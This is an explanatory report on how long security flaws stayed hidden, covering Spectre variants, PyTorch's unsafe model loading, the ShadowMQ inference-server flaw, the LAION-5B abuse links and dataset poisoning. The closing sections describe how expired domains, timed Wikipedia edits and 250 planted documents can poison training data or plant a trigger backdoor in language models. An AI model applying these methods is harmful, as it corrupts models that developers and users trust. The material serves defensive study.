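Anders Fogh, a researcher who came close to finding Meltdown, compares processor research to mapping unknown territory in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018). Researchers all start from the same published work, he argues, so they arrive at the same edge of the map. Around 2005, researchers learned to extract secrets by timing the cache, and a later technique called Flush+Reload made this far more precise. Hund, Willems and Holz (2013), in *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR*, used timing to find the kernel's location in memory.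 Their attack worked because the processor carries out much of a forbidden read before refusing it. In 2016, other researchers showed that branch prediction also leaked information. Fogh says that by the end of that year, Meltdown was "a single blind spot on the map".

A rough calculation supports the idea that the discovery rate had risen. If the rate had been constant, at an average of one discovery every twenty years, the chance of a second independent discovery within eight months of the first would have been 1 − e^(−0.67/20), or about 3%. The chance of at least two more in that time would have been about one in 1,800.

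Not all of the discoveries were independent, however. Lipp and colleagues write that they started investigating because of the activity around KAISER that followed Horn's report to Intel. Several of them had designed KAISER to hide the kernel's location. When large companies suddenly worked hard to get it into Linux, the Graz researchers suspected that it protected against something much worse, so they began their search knowing that a serious flaw probably existed. Kocher's group has a better claim to independence, because it learned of Project Zero's overlapping work only after reporting its own results. The 3% figure is therefore fairer, but it is only suggestive, because people pay special attention to flaws that several teams find at once.

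The earlier research probably made the discovery possible, but its timing also depended on who had time to try and who believed there was something to find. Fogh made the connection to speculative execution around the end of 2016 and proposed a joint project to the Graz researchers in March 2017. They were busy and, like Fogh, very sceptical that it would work. He continued in his spare time, but his attempt to read kernel memory, which he published in July, failed even though he had all the published ideas. Horn, who had not seen Fogh's results, had succeeded three months earlier. Fogh presents his account of how the earlier research led to the discovery as speculation, and it was made in hindsight. Researchers may have surrounded other blind spots in the same way and found nothing there.

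Once Spectre and Meltdown were public, others knew where to look for similar flaws. Schneier (2018) reports in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* that by November 2018 researchers had found seven more attacks, in addition to several variants from earlier in the year.

### Shielding chips that nobody can rebuild

KAISER was ready before the public announcement because its designers had made it for another purpose. It leaves the flaw in the processor but removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs, so a Meltdown attack has almost nothing to read. Intel-compatible processors require a few memory locations to remain visible, and Lipp and colleagues warn that these could reveal where the kernel is.

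The protection slows a program each time it makes a request to the kernel, because the processor has to switch between two views of memory. Early reports put the slowdown as high as 30%, according to Flashpoint, but it depends heavily on the program. If each request takes an extra 200 nanoseconds, a program that makes 10,000 requests a second loses 0.2% of its time, and one that makes a million loses 20%.

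Changing the processor's behaviour directly would often have been worse. Switching off out-of-order execution would stop Meltdown, but Lipp and colleagues say the loss of speed would be devastating. Making the processor finish its permission check before each read would delay every read. They preferred a new design in which the kernel always occupies the upper half of the address space, so that the processor can identify a forbidden address immediately. They expected this to reduce speed very little, but it would help only people who bought new processors.

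KAISER does not protect against Spectre, which needs changes in several places. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, can insert an instruction after a branch that stops the processor from working ahead. Doing this at every branch would severely slow programs down, but protecting only the sensitive parts is not enough, because an attacker can use any other code in the same program. Another compiler change, retpoline, replaces jumps to variable destinations with a sequence of instructions that keeps the processor from using a manipulated prediction. Both methods require developers to recompile existing software.

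Chip makers can also update microcode, the low-level instructions that control parts of a processor. These updates gave operating systems new ways to clear or restrict predictions, but they could not redesign the predictor. Kocher and colleagues described all software and microcode repairs as stop-gaps, and some have been faulty. Wikner (2024) found in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* that an Intel barrier meant to erase old predictions left some of them in place because of a microcode bug. A security team at Intel, AMD's main competitor, discovered that the variant of retpoline AMD had recommended was inadequate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finds Bug in AMD's Spectre Mitigation, AMD Issues Fix*.

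### Eight years of variants

Most later attacks on these defences belong to the form of Spectre that manipulates jumps. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, trace how repairs and attacks followed one another:

| Repair | How an attack got round it | Next repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline, which turns jumps into returns | Retbleed manipulated the predictions for returns | Extra protection for returns on Intel and AMD |
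| AMD's first protection for returns | Inception planted false return addresses | A safe address inserted just before each return |
| Separate predictions for the kernel and ordinary programs | Branch History Injection altered the processor's record of recent jumps | Clearing or isolating that record on entry to the kernel |
| Clearing or isolating the record | Training Solo made the kernel's own jumps interfere with one another | A new barrier instruction from Intel |

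Training Solo dates from 2025. So does Branch Privilege Injection, which exploited a delay in the way Intel processors update their predictions.

Trujillo and Yan's own attack, published in August 2026, exploits a short gap that many of these repairs always leave between cleaning or isolating the predictor and the kernel using it. An attacker can set a timer that makes the processor switch to a routine task during the gap, and handling that task contaminates the predictor again. On AMD processors the gap was only two instructions long, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses in your computer's processor*. The researchers slowed the processor down at that point so that the interruption would fall within the gap. On an AMD Zen 2 machine with current protections, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second and found the file containing the hashed administrator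 password in five of ten attempts.

Horn's 2017 attack on the same kind of prediction was about 270 times faster. The comparison is rough because the machines and targets differ, but it suggests that the repairs have made attacks much harder without ending them.

Trujillo and Yan reported their findings to AMD and Intel in February 2026. AMD released a patch. Intel confirmed the underlying behaviour but said in its *TONTOU* (2026) that it planned no additional guidance because it had not observed a complete real-world attack on its processors.

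In September, researchers from the VUSec group disclosed another variant, Branch Target Reuse. It affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate code while a program runs and are part of web browsers and the Linux kernel. The attack can obtain the hash of a Linux administrator password within minutes, according to Underhill (2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*).

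These variants make it hard to say when the hidden period ended. For Branch Target Reuse, it ended in 2017 if the variant counts as part of Spectre, and in 2026 if it counts as a separate flaw.

### A shared assumption

Meltdown is closer to an ordinary design mistake than Spectre is. It depends on a processor passing forbidden data to later instructions before blocking the access, which AMD's processors apparently did not do. A manufacturer can therefore avoid Meltdown without giving up out-of-order execution.

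Spectre arose because designers at competing companies assumed that wrong predictions had no effect on security as long as the processor discarded the results. The manuals that define how a processor must behave specified results but not what information the processor could leak while producing them, so a chip could fully meet its specification and still be vulnerable. On the day of publication, Intel rejected the words "flaw" and "bug", according to Flashpoint. Under the definition that Longpre and colleagues use, Spectre is clearly a flaw, because it lets one program break a policy that keeps another program's data private.

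Kocher and colleagues blame the technology industry's long focus on performance. They argue that a lasting solution needs new specifications of what a processor may reveal, and processors that conform to them. Without these, compiler and operating system developers have to guess what each chip will do. *SpecIBT* (2026) notes that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed even against the Linux kernel, despite years of work by many developers.

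RISC-V, an open processor architecture that many companies use for their own chips, provides the clearest evidence that the problem lies in the technique of working ahead. In August 2026, more than eight years after Spectre was published, researchers showed that commercial RISC-V processors from two makers, SiFive and T-Head, were vulnerable to all its major variants, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). On one of them, an attack read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. These chips used the same technique as Intel and Arm processors, but the software defences developed for those processors could not be transferred directly.

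## PyTorch and other machine learning libraries

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from its weights, but ordinary software trains, stores and runs it. Developers take much of that software from public packages such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for building neural networks. These packages have numbered releases and CVE records, so researchers can date their flaws in much the same way as flaws in Linux.

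### A median of 4.7 years to disclosure

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the public code of 52 open-source language models. That code uses 482 Python packages, and the researchers collected 890 vulnerabilities in them from the database of the security company Snyk. The median time from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure was 56.2 months.

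They used a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Take each age at which somebody disclosed a vulnerability. If n vulnerabilities were still undisclosed just before that age and d of them came out then, a share of 1 − d/n stayed undisclosed. Multiplying these shares gives the fraction still undisclosed at age t:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for all ages tᵢ up to t

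With ten vulnerabilities that come out one at a time, the fraction after two disclosures is 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%.

The method is useful in medicine because it can include patients who are still alive when the study ends. But Snyk's database contains only disclosed vulnerabilities, so none of the 890 corresponds to a surviving patient. The curve's median is therefore the ordinary median of their ages, and the method does not correct for truncation, the exclusion of vulnerabilities that are still undisclosed.

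It is also unclear how much the figure has to do with machine learning. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities. Django is a framework for building websites and Ansible is a tool for administering servers.

The starting dates are also a problem, because a database may mark every earlier version as affected when nobody has worked out which change introduced a flaw. TensorFlow has been in Python's package index since late 2016, so a flaw disclosed in 2021 would then seem to be four or five years old, even if it dated from 2020. TensorFlow vulnerabilities from 2021 make up 200 of the 890.

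Liu and colleagues compare their median with the 39-month median from an earlier study of 698 Python packages, and suggest that people scrutinise the packages behind language models less closely. That may be true, but very old flaws also had less time to come to light in the earlier study, which by itself would lower its median.

Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure, as coordinated disclosure is supposed to ensure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%, which were mostly in less popular packages. Many of the late fixes may have come from a single TensorFlow release, which fixed 117 low-severity vulnerabilities at once. About 249 vulnerabilities were fixed after disclosure, and about 115 of those were of low severity.

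A fix in a package helps a model's developers only if they install it. Of the 33 repositories that list the package versions they need, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. This somewhat overstates the danger. The researchers counted a range such as "version 2 or newer" as vulnerable if any version in it was, but a fresh installation would normally fetch the newest. Developers who updated a package for security reasons typically did so 11 days after the fixed version came out. But only 9 of the 52 repositories had made any security-related changes, so the 11-day figure excludes projects that never updated.

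### Why loading a model can run a program

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, which Python carries out in order. Some of these instructions import a function by name and call it, because many kinds of object can't be rebuilt any other way. Whoever writes the file can choose a harmful function, so opening a stranger's model can be as dangerous as running a stranger's program.

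This was a known property of pickle. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki calls it "inherently unsafe" and mentions an intern at ByteDance who attacked large training runs by putting malicious code into checkpoints, the files that store a model's weights during training.

PyTorch responded with a restricted loading mode called weights_only. The change that created it, PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, limits a pickle file to a short list of types: numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and a few PyTorch types such as tensors, the arrays that hold the weights. In this mode, the loader does not import anything named in the file. The mode was meant to let people load an untrusted file without running its author's code.

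PyTorch added the restricted mode in version 1.13, released on 28 October 2022 (PyTorch, 2022). It was off by default because turning it on would have broken programs that stored other kinds of object. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and made the restricted mode the default in version 2.6 as a security measure.

### CVE-2025-32434

By then, two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud had found that the restricted mode did not provide the promised protection. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025) recount noticing that it still accepted files in TorchScript, another PyTorch format. A TorchScript file contains a model's program as well as its weights, so the model can run without Python. The list of permitted types applied to ordinary pickle files, but PyTorch's loading function passed TorchScript files to a different loader. Zhou and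 Song found several weaknesses there and were eventually able to run their own code.

The flaw was in what the surrounding function did with a file before the restrictions applied, so a reviewer could have read all of the restricted pickle loader without finding it. The official documentation described the mode as safe, and Zhou and Song say nobody had challenged this for years.

They reported the flaw privately, but neither their account nor the advisory gives the date, so how long the fix took is unknown. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, released in January 2025, by making the restricted mode reject TorchScript files. The advisory followed on 18 April. The flaw had existed for 27 months when the fix came out, and people had relied on the mode for almost 30 months before learning it was unsafe.

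Version 2.6.0 was the first stable release without this flaw and the first to make the restricted mode the default. Before then, the users who wrongly relied on the mode for safety were those who had turned it on themselves as a precaution. Everyone else had been using ordinary pickle loading, which was well known to be dangerous.

The flaw also shows that a database's starting date can be misleading. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists all 38 versions from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected, but 22 of them did not have the restricted mode. Version 1.0.0 came out in December 2018, so counting from the first listed version gives 76 months to disclosure instead of 30. A model file could also run code in the older versions, but they had no mode that was supposed to prevent it.

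Some users remained exposed long after January 2025. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, had dealt with their own malicious-file problem by turning on PyTorch's restricted mode. That mode was itself flawed in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, so the fix did not work with them, as the developers explained in a later advisory (copied on Averlon's page about CVE-2025-24357).

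Linux distributions often keep an old version of a package and add individual security fixes to it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to a December 2025 announcement by the team that maintains older Debian releases. Fedora's patch, which adapts the fix to PyTorch 2.5.1, is dated 25 December. For people who depended on these packages, the patch gap was therefore about 11 months, much longer than the 11 days that Liu and colleagues measured in the projects that did update.

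### Another flaw in the same mode

Zhou found another flaw in the restricted mode, CVE-2026-24747, this time in the pickle loader. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published on 27 January, the loader did not properly check some of a file's instructions, or whether the amount of data matched the amount declared. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

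Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists its package of PyTorch 1.13.1 as vulnerable. If that is right, the flaw had existed for more than three years, nearly since the mode was introduced, and remained for a year after the TorchScript flaw was fixed. Zhou and Song found the TorchScript flaw by asking which files the mode accepted, whereas finding this one required a close look at how the mode handled the files it was designed for.

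PyTorch had meanwhile become more cautious about what it promised. Since 27 October 2025, its *Serialization semantics* has warned that the restricted mode only narrows the opportunities for attack, that a file can still crash the program, and that memory corruption "might still be possible". PT Security's *PT-2026-5024 · Facebook · Pytorch* (2025) gives the new flaw's publication date as 17 September 2025, four months before the advisory. If Zhou in fact reported the flaw that day, the warning appeared while the flaw was still under embargo.

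Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes research from the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference in which TorchScript files reached a memory flaw despite the restricted mode. The researchers demonstrated this on a running installation of OpenSearch, a search engine. Comparitech's short account does not give the PyTorch version, so this may be another flaw or a new use of the one from 2025.

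A more thorough remedy is to stop using a format that contains instructions. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights as plain data, so loading a file doesn't run code from its author. PyTorch can now read this format directly. The new format doesn't help with the many pickle files already in circulation.

### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in six servers

Pickle also caused security flaws in inference servers, the programs that run a trained model and answer users' requests. A large model can need several machines that exchange messages, and some servers use a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and unpickles it. If the connection is open to the network and doesn't check who is sending, anybody who can reach it can run code on the server.

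Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company's researchers came across this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. They reported it in September, according to the journalist Sharma, and Meta fixed it in October. When the researchers then examined other inference servers, they found nearly identical code in five of them:

| Project | CVE record | Fixed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format for plain data |
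| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None | Only partly, as of November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No, as of November 2025 | None |

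Much of the spread came from copying. The faulty file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. When developers use another project as a package, a tool can check its version number and warn them about a vulnerability. A copied file has no such link to its source, so it stays unchanged until somebody notices the resemblance.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls the flaw in Meta's code the root of the others. Oligo did find that flaw first, but the copying it documents starts with vLLM, and its report doesn't show that vLLM's developers took the code from Meta. Some of the six teams may have made the mistake independently. The ZeroMQ function makes it an easy mistake, and Oligo points out that documentation rarely warns about such risks.

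Meta's fix did not protect the other projects. It may have put them at greater risk, since Llama Stack is open source and anyone who read the change could see which function to look for elsewhere. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM remained vulnerable for about seven more months and Modular's server for eight. Oligo published its full account in November 2025, 13 months after Meta's fix, when two projects still had the flaw.

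The repairs also differed in how much protection they gave. Replacing pickle removes the danger from the messages, whereas TensorRT-LLM's check still accepts messages from anyone who has the key. vLLM's change protects only people who use the newer engine. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers in real use, but did not report how many ran the faulty code.

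CVE records list this episode as four separate vulnerabilities, each with its own dates, and don't include SGLang or Sarathi-Serve. It is also hard to define how long the flaw stayed hidden. Oligo doesn't say when the code was written or copied, and once its researchers knew what to look for, the age of each copy probably had little effect on how quickly they found it.

### Flagged models and what people build from them

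Developers copy models even more freely than code. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts more than two million. Anyone can download one, fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data), and publish the result as a new model.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced what had happened to 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the company Protect AI's database had flagged as vulnerable by January 2026. A model could be flagged because its file might contain code that runs on loading, its structure might hide a backdoor, or it might carry out unsafe operations while running. The database doesn't cover models with poisoned training data or assess the quality of a model's answers. It relies on automatic scans, so it can contain false alarms.

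The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the names of these models and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in 5,040 repositories. They also found 657 in applications hosted on Hugging Face. Some of these uses are harmless. The model with the most mentions, 976 in 350 repositories, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. But a search for exact names misses programs that assemble the name as they run.

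Only 136 of the flagged models had served as the starting point for others, but those had 419 derivatives, about half of which came from four models. The scanner had also flagged 43 of the derivatives, or about 10%. This may not be the rate at which flaws pass from one model to the next, because the scanner may not have checked the other derivatives.

For example, the scanner flagged distilbert-student, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, for code that could run when someone loads its pickle file. The model has more than 655,000 downloads, and people have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, most of which the scanner had not examined. Four of the 24 use the safer safetensors format, and the others still use pickle.

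How much a derivative inherits depends on the kind of flaw. Fine-tuning normally ends with the developer saving the weights to a new file, so malicious instructions in the original pickle file would run on that developer's computer but would not necessarily end up in the new model. A backdoor built into the model's structure is more likely to survive, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights but not the structure. Deleting or repairing the original does not fix the derivatives, just as Meta's fix did not fix the other servers.

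Hugging Face displays scan results, so these flaws were not hidden, unlike those in PyTorch. Nguyen and colleagues studied whether programs that load the models use those results. They looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and found no pattern of checking where a model came from or whether its file was intact.

They also found 533 places where a program loaded a model flagged for dangerous file contents in a way that could trigger the problem. In 272 of them, the program used a loading function with no protection of its own. In the other 261, protection was available, but the developer had switched it off or not turned it on.

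That last group is probably less dangerous than it seems. It includes calls to PyTorch's loading function that don't mention the restricted mode, and since version 2.6 such calls have used that mode automatically. The same line of code can therefore be unsafe with PyTorch 2.5 and much safer with a current version, and someone searching only the source code can't tell which case applies.

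## LAION-5B and poisoned training data

A safe file format protects the person who loads a model, but it does not change what the model has learned. Developers often train models on datasets that others collected, and a flaw in such a dataset can affect every model trained on it. On 31 March 2022, the non-profit organisation LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion images with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators.

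Each entry in LAION-5B gives an image's web address, its caption and a few extra values, including an estimate of how likely the image is to be unsafe. LAION doesn't distribute the images, so anyone who wants to train a model has to download them from the original websites. Beaumont (2022) explains in *LAION-5B* that the team took more than 50 billion candidates from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to discard about 90% of them. Beaumont warned that the dataset was uncurated and recommended it only for research.

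From the start, LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse, and nothing guaranteed that a link would still lead to the same image when somebody downloaded it.

### Finding images that researchers may not view

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published evidence of the first flaw on 20 December 2023. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), counted 3,226 images suspected of being child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside experts had validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

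US law doesn't let most researchers view abuse images, even to check what they are, so Thiel's team used Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. It turns an image into a short code and compares that code with those of known abuse images. The code still matches after small changes to the image, such as resizing. The team sent the service only web addresses, and the service fetched the images. Thiel described the procedure in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

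Thiel recalls that the service accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole list would have taken 37 years, so the team started with images that LAION's classifier had scored as probably unsafe. It passed each match to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at such material and could weed out mistakes. LAION had also published a numerical description of each image's content, which the team used to find entries similar to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. The team also used a classifier that can recognise abuse images missing from the databases. A US child protection centre supplied exact fingerprints of known images.

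People were unlikely to find anything without a way to narrow the search. The 1,008 validated images were about one in every 5.8 million entries, so a random sample of a million had only a 16% chance of containing one. Even Thiel's first sample, which came from an outside tip, produced no matches.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal images before the release. It used CLIP to compare images with a list of keywords, but Thiel says some of these were legal terms that are of little use with an image model. He thinks a child protection organisation could have helped LAION remove every image already in the databases.

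### When did somebody discover it?

The dataset's makers already knew this could happen. According to 404 Media, a LAION engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to remove such links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". That October, *Multimodal datasets*, an audit of the smaller LAION-400M, described pornographic images and images of rape in that dataset.

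In August 2022 a user told Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of LAION-5B, about an entry whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April 2023. But Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and found none.

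The flaw therefore stayed hidden for about five months if the first suspicious caption counts as the discovery, or nearly 21 months if Thiel's publication of confirmed cases does. The second figure seems more useful because Thiel's team was the first to establish that the images were there and roughly how many there were. The first still matters because a flaw can be rumoured for a long time before anyone with the right tools and legal permission checks for it.

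Thiel did not contact LAION before publication. His team reported the links to child protection organisations, which try to get the images removed from the websites that host them. LAION heard about the report from a Bloomberg journalist one day before it came out, and withdrew the dataset on 19 December. LAION (2024) complained that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months, and that an earlier warning could have reduced the harm. That is the usual argument for coordinated disclosure, and it has some force here because people were still downloading the list. But the 2022 report took seven months to get an answer, so a private message may not have brought quick action.

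### Removing links without publishing a map to them

Deleting the links to abuse images from the list would make them easy to find, because anyone who had kept the old version could compare it with the new one. Thiel had begun the project hoping to get the links removed, but this problem made him doubt that LAION could clean the dataset at all.

LAION removed far more entries than it needed to. It obtained about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and more from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints of its own images, so nobody had to open a link, and found 2,236 matches. It removed these entries and about 65 million others that its classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious. The cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, 29 months after the original. A stricter version leaves out about 176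 million entries.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. But that bound covers only images its partners already knew about, and the comparison relied on exact fingerprints, which fail to match if any detail of the file changes. Thiel found that about 30% of the links he checked were dead, and he guessed that the true number was two to five times what his team had detected. Both figures are only rough guides to how many abuse images people downloaded in 2022, when more of the links still worked.

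### Copies and trained models

LAION asked everyone with a copy of the old list to delete or clean it, but could not make them do so. Anyone who had downloaded the images probably had illegal files on their disks.

Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them to produce explicit images, and said that most of the harm came from models, not the dataset. The Stanford report recommended ending distribution of such models where feasible unless they had safety measures. At the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed one. Runway, the company that released Stable Diffusion 1.5, took it off Hugging Face about eight months later, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports, but this did not affect the copies people already had.

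It's unclear how much the abuse images changed what these models can do. Thiel's report says the images probably had some influence, but also that a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity and about children, so one trained only on legal images might still be able to produce abuse images. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B and developed other versions of Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the list.

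The US Federal Trade Commission had by then required companies to delete models in five cases where they had obtained data improperly. Such an order works best against a company that runs the only copy of its model, and it can do little about a model that anyone can download.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

An older dataset had an obvious flaw for much longer. Researchers at MIT and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images by taking nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and collecting pictures that search engines returned for each one. WordNet includes slurs, and the researchers' program used them as labels. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with one racist slur, according to VentureBeat.

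Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, drew attention to these labels and wrote that nobody had audited the dataset. MIT took the dataset offline around 1 July 2020, after journalists asked about the paper's findings. The creators said its 32-by-32-pixel images were too small and too numerous for people to check reliably. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020) dates the dataset to 2008, when the paper describing it appeared, which makes the flaw about twelve years old at removal. VentureBeat says the creators introduced the dataset in 2006, which would make the flaw about fourteen years old.

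Unlike the illegal links in LAION-5B, these labels were easy to find. The dataset had about 76,000 categories, and searching their names for a slur would have taken seconds. The labels lasted so long because the people who used the dataset to compare image-recognition methods had no reason to read them.

The creators asked users to delete their copies, but could not recall smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, which reuses some of the images with new labels. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that withdrawn datasets often remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers. There is no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. The paper cites a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which the creators did not explain. Without an explanation, a researcher who finds an old copy can't tell whether it is safe to use.

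### Buying part of a dataset

The second flaw in LAION-5B came from the decision to publish links instead of images. The owner of a website can replace an image at any time, and when an owner stops paying for a domain name, somebody else can buy it and control what its links deliver to anyone who downloads the dataset. An attacker who controls a link can use it for data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its users see different content at the same address.

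They looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022, then checked which of the expired ones were for sale and at what price. Some of their results, including updated figures from 2023, are:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
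| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| LAION-5B, English part | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost about $60 a year. To find out how many images an attack would need, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified an image they had chosen in advance. When they tried to get a chosen image labelled as unsafe for work, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

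Older datasets are mostly easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, so the flaw gets worse every year even if nobody changes the dataset. It can also be serious from the start. COYO-700M was released during the research, and an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of it that same day. Some domains had already expired while the links were being collected, which took nearly a year.

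An attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domain. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, always replying that the image did not exist. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, meaning domains with both a new owner and new images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but this is limited evidence because they examined only a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains with at least one changed image.

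### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed that they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image. A downloading program can then discard any image whose fingerprint doesn't match. Six datasets added fingerprints, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

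LAION calculated its fingerprints in March 2023, a year after it released LAION-5B. If it used freshly downloaded images, any image an attacker had swapped in during that year would also pass the fingerprint check. In 2024, LAION compared the same fingerprints with the child protection lists, so the repair for poisoning also made it possible to remove the material on those lists.

Strict checking rejects many usable images, because most changes to images are harmless. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints exactly. Websites had resized or recompressed the rest. A user who turns on the check therefore loses about two thirds of the dataset to prevent an attack that nobody has seen, so some users would understandably leave it off. Three large datasets released after the researchers first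 published their results had no fingerprints.

The same study describes a way to poison text from Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but many developers train on official copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying program goes through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach an article, usually to within half an hour, and change the article just beforehand. The volunteers' correction would then come too late for that copy. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected limits on rapid editing to prevent anything on that scale. They told Wikipedia's operators about the weakness and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for a day so that it could include corrections. The operators acknowledged the weakness.

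### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents even when the training dataset is larger. Its experiments were the largest of this kind up to that time. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the dataset, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, bigger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more documents.

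They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

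The researchers planted a harmless backdoor meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. On their scale, a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

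The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the text would have had to place about 155,000 documents, roughly 600 times as many.

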